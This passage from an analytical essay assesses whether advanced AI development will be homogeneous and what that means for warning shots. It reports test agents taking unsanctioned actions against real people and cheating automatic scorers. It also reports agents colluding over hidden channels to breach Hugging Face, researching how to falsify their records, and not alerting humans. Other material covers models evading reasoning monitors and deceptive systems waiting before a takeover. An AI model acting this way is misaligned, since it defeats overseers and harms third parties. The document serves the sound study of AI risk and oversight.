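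Similarity also affects how well AI systems can supervise one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without seeing the correct answers. The markers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as right, but only 67 per cent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51 per cent against 41). If five companies' systems have the same blind spots, each company gains less from having another company's system inspect its own.

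### Similar answers to open questions

Multiple-choice questions have a right answer, so good models should converge on it. Convergence would be more surprising on questions with many equally good answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 70 models, 25 of which it describes in detail. Each model responded 50 times to each of 100 open-ended requests, which were based on real chatbot conversations and included one for a metaphor about time.

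The researchers turned every response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists using cosine similarity, which gives identical responses a score of 1. Responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, while the average score for two different models answering the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs of models. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used several of the same phrases in an advertisement for phone cases, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

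Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that responses to unrelated requests are the wrong baseline, because any two sensible responses to the same request will share a subject, a language and much of their vocabulary. Using responses that Jiang's team had shared, they compared pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The least similar pairs of models in Jiang's study scored 0.71, so their responses may be no more alike than responses that express different ideas.

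Some similarity remains. Schaeffer and colleagues used two methods to identify different ideas, and 20 or 32 per cent of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, depending on the method. The corresponding figure in *Artificial Hivemind* was 61 per cent, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. But that figure comes from comparing responses from a single model, so it is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that they resemble one another.

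The time metaphors are easier to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 of them from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80 per cent compared time to a river, down from 90 per cent in the original data. They dispute the earlier description of the responses as a river cluster and a weaver cluster, because weaving appeared in only 3 per cent of the original responses. *Artificial Hivemind* now describes two visually prominent regions in a plot and presents the unrelated pairs only as a reference for the scale. Nobody in this exchange disputes that models from rival companies usually compare time to a river.

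People might choose the river metaphor too, since it goes back at least to Heraclitus. *Artificial Hivemind* doesn't show whether the models are more alike than people, because Jiang's team did not collect human responses to the same requests. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human responses in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. A separate study by Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that language models resemble one another on creative tasks much more than people do, which is some evidence that the similarity is unusual.

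Schaeffer and colleagues also asked models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid what most language models would say. With these prompts, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48 to about 35 per cent, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly and more responses became hard to classify. Similarity under an ordinary prompt may therefore overstate how alike the systems will be when people give them different instructions.

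### Traits that pass between related models

Similar outputs don't show whether two models are alike inside. An experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), comes closer to testing this. They instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with, for example, cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, which contained no references to cats. The student sometimes began to name the cat as its favourite animal.

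Cloud and colleagues found that this happened mostly when the teacher and student shared a base model. They argued mathematically that if two networks start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other's outputs moves its weights in a similar direction, even when the outputs have nothing to do with the trait. The experiment suggests that a hidden trait can spread among descendants of one model but not to a separately trained rival.

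Later work has weakened this conclusion but not overturned it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small models whose origins they could control. They counted a success when a student became more likely to name the teacher's preferred animal than any control student was. The control students had learned from numbers generated by a teacher without the preference.

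| Relation between teacher and student | Share of runs that succeeded | Median rise in the chance of naming the animal, among successes |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

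Transfer therefore does not require a shared origin, but it is far weaker without one. The table may overstate transfer between unrelated pairs, because its medians leave out unsuccessful runs. The frequencies of the numbers seem to explain part of the effect. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same frequencies, 40 to 92 per cent of the effect survived in one family of models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in another.

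Larger models show a similar gap. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports on two student models, one Qwen and one Llama, trained on a million number sequences generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student then named the cat in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, while the Llama student did so in only a few per cent. Both results come from a single run per setting, though smaller repeated runs agreed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that an ordinary chatbot and a version that reasons before it answers, both built on the same base model, shared an internal signal for such traits, but models from different families did not.

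This supports part of Hubinger's view. Fine-tuning evidently leaves much of the original model in place, so two products built on the same weights may share hidden properties as well as visible ones. It also limits the view, because copying a rival's methods seems to preserve much less than copying its weights. But numbers are an unusually narrow channel for passing on traits. According to Tang and colleagues, other researchers have passed preferences between model families through ordinary text, so a model trained on text from a competitor's model might pick up some of that model's traits. A fondness for cats is also far simpler than a tendency to deceive, so these percentages should not be read as chances of inheriting misalignment.

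### Conduct under test

Hubinger cared most about whether systems are alike in their alignment, which is the hardest similarity to measure. Two models could make the same chemistry mistakes and both compare time to a river, yet differ in whether they stay within the limits their users set. An accident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provides a rare comparison of models on this point.

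In July 2026 AISI gave several models a difficult computer security task. According to its *Incident Report*, some of the agents went beyond the test and took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The attempts included deception that nobody had asked for. The most serious of them failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

In 122 runs with seven models, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models had different numbers of runs, so the share of each model's runs with an unsanctioned action is more informative than the number of actions.

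| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

On these figures, Mythos 5 overstepped in 21 per cent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 per cent. If the two models were equally prone to overstep and the runs were independent, there would be only about a 2 per cent chance that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for at most one of the ten runs with an overstep.

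But the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, which left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so one unusual run may have caused several others. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, though agents sometimes broke them even when the prompt wasn't faulty.

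The institute had also deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous uses, so the results can't show how often the public versions would behave this way. It is unclear when the agents understood they were dealing with real people. The incident shows that such behaviour is possible, but it is weak evidence about how much the two models differ in alignment.

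Even a reliable difference in frequency might not refute Hubinger, who expected systems to be aligned to approximately the same degree. Both models overstepped their limits to complete their assigned task, and AISI connects the episode with other recent incidents reported by OpenAI and Anthropic. The same training pressures could have produced the same fault in both models, but more strongly in one. Whether that counts as homogeneity depends on how often the fault appears and how much harm one occurrence can do. A company choosing between the models might care a great deal whether the rate is 21 or 3 per cent, while someone who fears that a single failure could be catastrophic would find both rates unacceptable.

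### Hubinger's reasons in 2026

Hubinger's expectation about cost has held up well. Epoch AI notes that developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. A developer that trained a model on 30,000 chips could therefore use those chips to run about a thousand copies at 30 chips each.

Hubinger was less accurate about competitors, whom he expected the cost of training to reduce to one original developer and a few imitators. Most organisations do use somebody else's model, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek all train their own. Hubinger had allowed for exceptions such as governments with security concerns, but most of these developers are private companies that could have licensed a rival's model and chose not to. Separate training leaves room for the differences in hidden traits that Tang and colleagues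 found.

His claim that competitors would copy one another's methods looks stronger. Most large language models use some form of transformer, pre-training on text and later fine-tuning, and the studies of shared errors suggest that this produces similar behaviour across companies. But the studies cannot separate the effect of copying methods from the effects of using similar data or learning about the same world. They also reveal little about the later stages of training, where developers try to instil the behaviour they want.

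The evidence on whether similarity lasts from one generation to the next is indirect. A developer that fine-tunes an old model into a new one probably passes on some hidden traits. The trait experiments suggest that much less will carry over if the developer pre-trains the successor from new starting weights, unless the old model helps write the training data. Hubinger also expected the earlier system to help align the later one, but none of these experiments tests that.

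His last reason was that reckless developers would arrive late, with systems too weak to matter. It is too early to judge this, since it concerns a time when the leaders are far beyond the first advanced AI. But he treated newcomers as the main source of dangerous differences, and in AISI's tests, models from two leading developers took the unsanctioned actions.

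## Does similarity remove early warnings and make coordination easy?

Hubinger thought a warning shot for deception unlikely in a homogeneous takeoff, because deceptive systems that share their goals can afford to wait.

Suppose a deceptive system has a 20 per cent chance of success if it acts now and a 90 per cent chance if it waits a year, but there is an 85 per cent chance that its developer will replace it before then with a model that has different goals. Waiting gives it only a 13.5 per cent chance of success (0.15 × 0.9), so it does better to act now, with an 80 per cent chance of failing and alerting everyone. If its replacement would have the same goals, waiting gives a 90 per cent chance of achieving those goals, whichever model makes the attempt.

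### Five ways to get a warning

Shah replied that an impatient system is only one possible source of a warning. He listed five, and he and Hubinger disagreed about how many of them similarity affects.

| How the warning arises | Shah on the effect of similarity | Hubinger on the effect of similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A system too crude to count as aligned or misaligned does something bad, and people see that stronger systems built the same way would deceive them | Little or none | Unsure, but would not call this a warning shot for deception |
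| A misaligned system bungles a deceptive plan, and people catch it | Little or none | Makes it less likely |
| A capable misaligned system expects its developer to replace it, so it tries a plan that will probably fail | Little or none | Makes it less likely |
| A person demonstrates convincingly that a system is misaligned | Little or none | None, but would not call this a warning shot |
| Another AI demonstrates that a system is misaligned | Makes it less likely | Makes it less likely |

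Shah agreed that similarity could remove the warning in the last row, because an honest AI can expose a deceptive one only if both exist. But he expected much of the warning to come from crude failures, bungled plans and human demonstrations. He argued that similarity could remove those only if AI systems as a group went from barely being able to deceive anyone to being able to carry out a coordinated takeover, without trying and failing in between. That would be a jump in capability, and the usual arguments against jumps apply to groups of systems as much as to single ones. If Shah is right, whether warnings appear depends mostly on whether capabilities grow continuously, and similarity adds little.

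Hubinger answered that in a homogeneous takeoff either all the systems would act against people or none would, and a coordinated attempt would be less likely to fail. A system facing replacement would have less reason to risk an attempt, since its successor would probably be deceptive too and have similar goals. If a model were too incompetent to hide its deception, its developers would presumably notice during training and not deploy it.

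The reply about replacement works only if the successor really does inherit the goals, which Shah doubted.

The reply about bungled plans is weaker, because a larger conspiracy has more members who can reveal it. If each of 1,000 copies independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the plan, the chance that at least one would reveal it is 63 per cent. Copies that work for different users under different instructions might well slip up independently. They would also share their misjudgements, so if one copy overrated its chances of success, the rest probably would too. They might then all act too early, in which case similarity would make warnings rarer but much harder to miss.

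### Whether the argument needs a jump

Kokotajlo defended Hubinger against the charge that he was assuming a discontinuity. He argued that a system's ability to take over the world, its ability to deceive people, and its ability to know whether it could currently take over might all improve gradually. If the abilities to deceive and to judge its own chances developed before the ability to take over, the first attempt would succeed, because no system would try until it was likely to succeed.

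He compared this to a mutiny. Sailors who plan to mutiny can gain strength steadily for months without the captain getting any warning, because they keep quiet until morale is low enough and enough of the crew know that the others would join them.

Shah eventually agreed that the first AI to attempt a takeover might succeed, but he didn't think this mattered much, because he expected AI systems to deceive people about smaller things first. A system might, for example, trick a chief executive into giving it all the company's money. Kokotajlo answered that the executive would try to recover the money and shut the system down, so a system that cared about the long term would usually not try this. He allowed for exceptions, such as a system that used the money to set up a copy of itself in North Korea.

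Shah objected that, by the same reasoning, no human would ever deceive another until they could take over the world. Kokotajlo thought the comparison failed because people live in the equivalent of a slow takeoff with many varied actors. Shah replied that people are more alike than he expects AI systems to be. Evolution used a lot of resources to produce one design, and each new person is a slightly altered copy who grows up in a fairly similar environment. Developers, however, train a protein-folding system and a chatbot on entirely different tasks.

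The mutiny example shows that warnings could be absent without a jump, but not that they probably will be. Kokotajlo said he might accept Shah's weaker claim that a lack of warnings would probably be due to a discontinuity. The order in which the abilities mature is also uncertain. Sailors know their ship and captain, but an AI system would have to estimate its chances against defences it had never tested, and it could not practise without risking discovery.

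Kokotajlo's argument doesn't require similarity either, since a single patient system could also wait. Similarity matters because it removes the pressure to hurry. Even a system that judges its chances perfectly may gamble if it expects to lose everything by waiting.

### How much harm a warning requires

Part of the dispute was about what "warning shot" meant. Shah counted a boat-racing program that OpenAI had trained some years earlier, which learned to go in circles collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. It harmed nobody, but it helped persuade researchers that a badly chosen reward can lead to bad behaviour. Hubinger required real-world harm from a deployed model, and likened the difference to studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory versus having Chernobyl as an example. Kokotajlo had assumed that someone would have to die or lose millions of dollars, because he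 thought the purpose of a warning shot was to alert people who had ignored the evidence so far.

Shah thought less dramatic evidence could be enough. He thought politicians would act if experts agreed and could explain simply what might go wrong, and that a failure researchers caught during training could help produce that agreement. Kokotajlo moved towards Shah's definition, partly because Shah talked to more AI experts than he did. But Kokotajlo still expected minor incidents to make institutions only moderately more cautious, and thought a failed takeover would have a much larger effect.

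At Kokotajlo's suggestion, Shah estimated the probabilities of warnings of different sizes. He assumed no jump in capability. For each size, he also assumed that the alignment problem would still be unsolved in practice when AI systems that could deliberately do that much damage were doing a significant share of the world's work.

| Size of the warning | One of Shah's examples | Probability |
|---|---|---|
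| Causes little extra caution | A robot hand moves in front of a ball so that it only appears to grasp it | Has already happened |
| Minor damage, mostly to trust | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing that its user would disapprove | 95% |
| Comparable to a crime | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major damage and huge news | An AI blows up an enemy building after hiding the plan from its own users | 60% |
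| Failed takeover | An AI tries to take over the world and people stop it | 20% |

Someone who counts only failed takeovers could therefore accept all of Shah's figures and still say that a warning is unlikely. But Shah and Hubinger disagree about more than the definition, since Shah also rejected Hubinger's expectation when Kokotajlo restated it using Hubinger's own standard of real-world harm.

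### Bargaining between copies

Hubinger separately claims that similar systems will cooperate easily. Shah doubted this argument because it would also apply to people, who are very similar to one another and still fail to coordinate or strike bargains.

Even systems with identical weights can have incompatible goals, because some goals are indexical, meaning that they refer to whoever holds them. Two copies that each aim to own the same house are in conflict, whereas two copies that both aim for a particular charity to own it are not.

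Being identical can still help rivals reach an agreement. Suppose two copies each demand a share of $100, and neither gets anything if the demands total more than $100. A copy that realises the other will reason exactly as it does can see that any demand above $50 will fail, because the other will demand the same. But if one copy already holds the money, the two are in different positions, and neither can predict the other's choice from its own alone.

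Hubinger expected AI systems to have some indexical goals, at least if they were aligned with users who had such goals, but he also expected the systems to be much more alike than people are. He then said his main point was only that people with aligned AI would never have to bargain with a misaligned AI. Shah found this more reasonable. He had been thinking of the risks of people controlling dangerous technology such as nuclear weapons, and he agreed that a misaligned AI would make those risks worse.

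The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it depends entirely on the systems being equally aligned. It also leaves open how well AI systems would bargain for people with opposing interests. Another commenter pointed out that similarly designed systems might find it easier to check each other's intentions and might share a sense of fairness. That would help them trust each other's promises, but it would also make their threats more believable. A system that knows others will believe its threats may be more willing to commit to carrying them out. Developers might also tune each system to represent its own user, which could reduce the systems' agreement about fairness.

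The same commenter noted that some methods of avoiding disaster work only if every party uses them. One is to give an AI a harmless extra goal, so that anyone who wants to threaten its user will threaten that goal instead. Similarity would make it more likely that all the systems had this safeguard, provided developers introduced it before the systems began to diverge.

### The Hugging Face incident

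In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a set of difficult computer security tasks, many of them impossible, and had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel and that about 700 of these joined the attack. Most wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat to get passing scores.

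About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of a single internal research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, so the incident gives some idea of how readily copies work together. As the attack grew, 533 agents were active on the message board, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. Agents divided up the work, passed on their notes when their runs were ending, and shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. Some risked failing their tasks to find out something that would help the others, occasionally after other agents had pressed them to.

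Shah's point about self-regarding goals also applies. One agent proposed an experiment that several others tried, but when its own turn came, it decided that the little it might add was not worth the risk to its own task and withdrew minutes before finishing. Another agent accidentally impersonated a third, and some agents later began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who wrote them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that agents got in each other's way, and quotes one complaining that others had ignored its requests to pause. The copies evidently needed rules and proofs of identity, as people do, but they set these up within days.

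It is hard to tell how much of the cooperation came from similarity. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messaging grew out of training agents to work together on a shared task. The agents also had little to bargain over, since a general method of cheating would have helped nearly all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol took part too, though it comes from the same company and may have had similar training. A better test would give pairs of copies and pairs of unrelated models equal training in teamwork, put them in the same conflict of interest, and compare how often each kind of pair reached an agreement.

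The incident also bears on Shah's fifth kind of warning, in which one AI exposes another. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and at least one refused to take part. But in about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human and only three to six that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job or saw no easy way to do it. This supports Hubinger's expectation that similar systems will not expose one another, though the agents from the second model didn't report the attack either.

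### The warnings OpenAI received

People did find out, and the size of the group helped. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to similar activity in a test, but the staff on call advise that they need not stop it |
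| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents causes an outage, and staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal system |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after repairs, and agents set up a new message board the next day |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and then links it to the attack |
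| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The victim thus told the public about the attack four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

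Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some signals could have led to an earlier response, and says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. This fits Kokotajlo's view that minor warnings increase caution only modestly. Staff repaired the faults they had found and restarted the tests within two days. After the attack on another company, OpenAI quarantined the internal model's weights and delayed its most advanced training runs.

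OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". On Shah's scale it is at least comparable to a crime. It is less clear whether it meets Hubinger's definition, because the harm was real but the model mainly responsible was a research prototype under test, which the company never intended to release.

### Why the incident does not settle the dispute

Hubinger's prediction was about deceptively aligned systems, which would behave well during tests, whereas these agents misbehaved during a test in order to score well on it. They worked hard to deceive the automatic scorer, and even researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. Agents with such a short-term aim had little reason to wait for a better opportunity. Hubinger and Shah could both have expected them to act early and leave traces,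 so the incident is little evidence for either side.

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* gives Ajeya Cotra's (2026) personal view of an incident she helped to investigate. She calls it a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last. She thinks the agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky, but could easily have tried harder if they had been concerned about human investigators instead of a scorer. Later groups of agents might cover their tracks better, and companies might conceal the problem. She expects that within about six months the leading agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.

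Her worry is reasonable, but "easily" goes beyond the evidence. The falsified records the investigators found were small tests that were easy to spot, and the investigators saw no agent succeed in altering its record afterward. Hiding 700 agents from people would also require more than altering transcripts, since the agents had already caused an outage and left traces in another company's systems.

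However, the investigators might have missed the more careful deceptions. They had six days on site and an enormous number of messages to read, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of the attackers were instances of that same model. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

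## How far behind the leading developers are outsiders?

The simplest measure of what outsiders are missing is the release lag, the time between a model's first use inside its developer and its availability to anyone else. Developers rarely publish the date of first use, so most lags are estimates. The newsletter writer Thompson (2026) lists several he has logged in *Public access delays to intelligence & the Claude Fable 5 ban*. *How useful is the information you get*, a Redwood Research post by Buck and Anders, adds the lag for OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1.

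| Model | Start of the count | Open to the public | Lag | Had the developer announced it in the meantime? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | 264 days | Yes |
| GPT-3 | 29 May 2020 | 18 November 2021 | 538 days | Yes |
| GPT-4 | 31 August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 195 days | No |
| o1 | November 2023 or earlier | September 2024 | About 10 months | No |
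| Claude Mythos, released with safeguards as Fable 5 | 24 February 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 105 days | Yes, from April |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | Never; OpenAI shelved it in September 2026 | None | Yes |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Unknown | Not by late November 2026 | Still running | Yes |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. The counts for GPT-2 and GPT-3 start when OpenAI announced the models and measure how long outsiders waited to use them. The GPT-4 count measures how long outsiders waited to learn that the model existed. The count for o1 starts with the earliest sign of "Q*", the project behind it, and probably overstates the lag because it includes the time spent turning an early version of the method into a finished model.

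The table can't show a trend either, because Thompson and the Redwood post both list only notable delays. A model released three weeks after training would not have been on either list.

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* is the nearest thing to a systematic series, but it measures how long after the American release a model reaches the EU and UK, rather than how far outsiders are behind developers. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Developers delayed or withheld 11 per cent of the models in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK. In the UK they never delayed the model that ranked highest on Epoch's index. In the EU they did so once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, though programmers there could use the model through the developer interface from the first day. Europeans have therefore usually been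 able to use a leading model as soon as Americans could, and most of the outsiders' lag comes before any public release.

### Whether the gap is shrinking

Buck and Anders think developers now release models fairly soon after training and testing them, because competition has become too strong for anyone to hold back a leading model for seven months.

Buck, the post's first author, tries to quantify how much more insiders know than he does. He imagines choosing between a job at a leading AI company, with access to its private information, and a crystal ball that shows him what he would otherwise learn *n* months from now. He would be indifferent at about *n* = 2.5. The median answer from company staff he has asked is similar.

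At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, 2.5 months of progress is about 3 points, a small gap that is roughly the margin of error on a leading model's score. But Buck is estimating the value of all the private information that helps with safety, and he considers early knowledge of capabilities the less important part. Insiders have a larger advantage in knowing how companies train a model's character, which alignment problems come up, and how managers react to evidence of them.

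Buck is also an unusually well-placed outsider, who talks to company researchers all the time and sometimes hears things that sound like leaks. A member of parliament is presumably much further behind. Ordinary employees don't see everything either. Buck guesses that a technical job closes more than half of the gap between an external researcher and the chief executive, which would put the chief executive less than five months ahead of him, if leads measured in months can simply be added together.

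Acharya and Delaney, in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, August 2025), expected the gap to grow. They gave the example of an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad but that OpenAI did not plan to release for months. Like Stix and colleagues, they thought developers would have increasing reason to keep their best models for their own research, and might never release some of the most capable ones.

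The two forecasts disagree mostly about timing, and the disagreement depends on how close the competition stays. Buck and Anders also expect the gap to widen if one company's AI speeds up its research enough to put it safely ahead, since it would then be under less pressure to release anything. They add that products are becoming less informative, because a customer who buys a finished research assistant learns less about the underlying model than one who can query the model directly.

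Acharya and Delaney also see a benefit in the delay, because security firms could use a new model to find and repair software weaknesses before criminals get anything as good. A shorter delay helps outsiders see what is coming but gives defenders less time to prepare.

### The delays of 2026

Neither forecast gave much weight to the reasons that developers actually offered in 2026, which were mostly about danger.

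Anthropic announced Mythos in April but gave it only to selected organisations because of the model's skill at computer security (Schneier 2026, *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*). Fable, the version with safeguards, followed in June. Different outsiders therefore had different lags, which a single figure would hide. According to Buck and Anders, anyone could read test results about a month after Anthropic began using the model internally. Companies that run critical infrastructure got access in the spring, and the public waited 105 days for Fable.

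In late September, OpenAI called off its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026). Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to worries among the company's own researchers. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done, as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

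GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, about seven weeks later, which was a short delay for the public. The real lag could be two months or six, because nobody outside OpenAI knows when its staff started to use GPT-6.1. OpenAI's documentation, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model the company has deployed externally that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. The word "externally" leaves open whether an internal model met the threshold earlier, and by how much.

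### Models known only by their results

Outsiders know some models only through their output. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, that he had produced with an unreleased research version of Claude. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and its mathematical library said they had formally verified the proof.

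Proofs are unusually good evidence of hidden capability, because anyone with the right software can check one without access to the model or trust in its developer. But they are poor evidence about the rate of progress, because outsiders can't tell from a finished proof how many attempts failed, how much computing the successful one took, how much a human contributed, or how old the model was. The developer also chooses what to publish and when.

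For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models are hard or impossible to control in internal tests, and that staff are arguing about whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some staff want to stop training new models.

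Her sources are anonymous, and people who want their employers to slow down have a reason to stress the danger. The published mathematics is some independent evidence for the claim about capability. There is less evidence for the claim about control, although OpenAI's stated reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 also support it. Neither company has announced a general halt to releases.

The article bears on the old objection that an intelligence explosion couldn't be kept secret because somebody would talk. More than two dozen people did talk, but the public learned only that the models are "far more powerful", without scores or dates, and nobody can estimate a rate of progress from that. Outsiders have to estimate the rate from the trend in released models, which they see late, and from the developers' own figures on how much of their research AI now does, which nobody else can fully check.

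Developers may also be getting worse at seeing what their own models are doing. Researchers have relied on reading the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it acts. Mills's sources describe advanced internal models that hide this reasoning or write a cover story for whoever is monitoring them. OpenAI reports, in documentation that Zvi discusses, that GPT-6.2 Astra evades such monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests. An inspector with complete access to the company's records would have the same problem.

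### How late incidents become public

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The public learned of this in September, two to four months later. The break-in at Hugging Face became public within days, but in that case Hugging Face had noticed it and announced it itself.

This suggests that delay depends a good deal on who finds the evidence. A company damaged by another developer's agent can disclose the incident itself, but when the only clear record is in the developer's logs, the public has to wait for the developer to read them, understand them and decide to publish. Two incidents are too few to establish a pattern, and undisclosed incidents can't be counted.

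### What the law requires

Most product regulation begins when a company puts something on the market. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined how the main American and European rules for advanced AI apply to a model that is never released. They found that the rules cover internal models, but unevenly.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
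|---|---|---|---|
| Is internal use covered? | Probably, if the company puts the system into service in the EU | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers whose models have a link to New York |
| Routine information for regulators | A high-level account of the company's safety procedures | A confidential risk summary every quarter | A confidential risk summary every quarter |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Duty applies throughout the model's life | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

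The RAISE Act takes effect only on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The EU's AI Act applies when a company puts a system into service, which includes supplying it for the company's "own use". The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper doubt that this exemption would cover a model that speeds up commercial AI development. General-purpose models fall under separate provisions that mention only placing a model on the market. A recital, which is explanatory text attached to the Act, closes most of this gap by treating a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system that goes into service.

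The Code of Practice, which fills in the details for companies that sign it, requires a detailed report on a model when the company places it on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators would not get this report for a purely internal model. This may conflict with the recital, because if internal use counts as placing the model on the market, the report should arguably be due as well, though no one has tested this argument.

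California's and New York's statutes explicitly cover internal use. Large developers must explain how they assess the risk of catastrophe from it, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also review their assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither statute defines "extensively", so a company can be unsure, or claim to be unsure, whether its use qualifies. This is the first of three gaps that Kwon and Casper identify.

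Their next gap concerns timing. A company might assess a model in January, then fine-tune it every day in February and connect it to new tools. By March it could be a substantially different system. The company decides which changes are large enough to disclose, and it may judge each one too small. Just before each quarterly summary arrives, the regulator's latest information is three months old. That is a little longer than the period for Buck's crystal ball, which relies on gossip.

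The last gap is that regulators can't easily find out what they haven't been told. The state laws require summaries but not the underlying test data, and provide no independent way to verify the summaries. A proposed federal law would let officials demand a company's code and model weights, but they would have to know which company to ask, and nothing would alert them to a model used only inside a company. New York's law requires large developers to register every two years, which identifies the companies but not their models. California's law has no register, but unlike New York's, it protects employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report concerns.

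American nuclear inspectors, by contrast, are stationed at the plants and have access to live monitoring data, so they don't have to wait for the operator to describe an accident.

### What developers could disclose

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose specific questions about internal deployment. The questions cover any model that does privileged work inside a developer, such as writing training data or maintaining the systems that train its successors, even if the public can use the same model. This scope is wider than the usual definition of internal deployment, and would apply to a company that released its best model on the first day and also set 100,000 copies of it to work on the next one.

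| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose |
|---|---|
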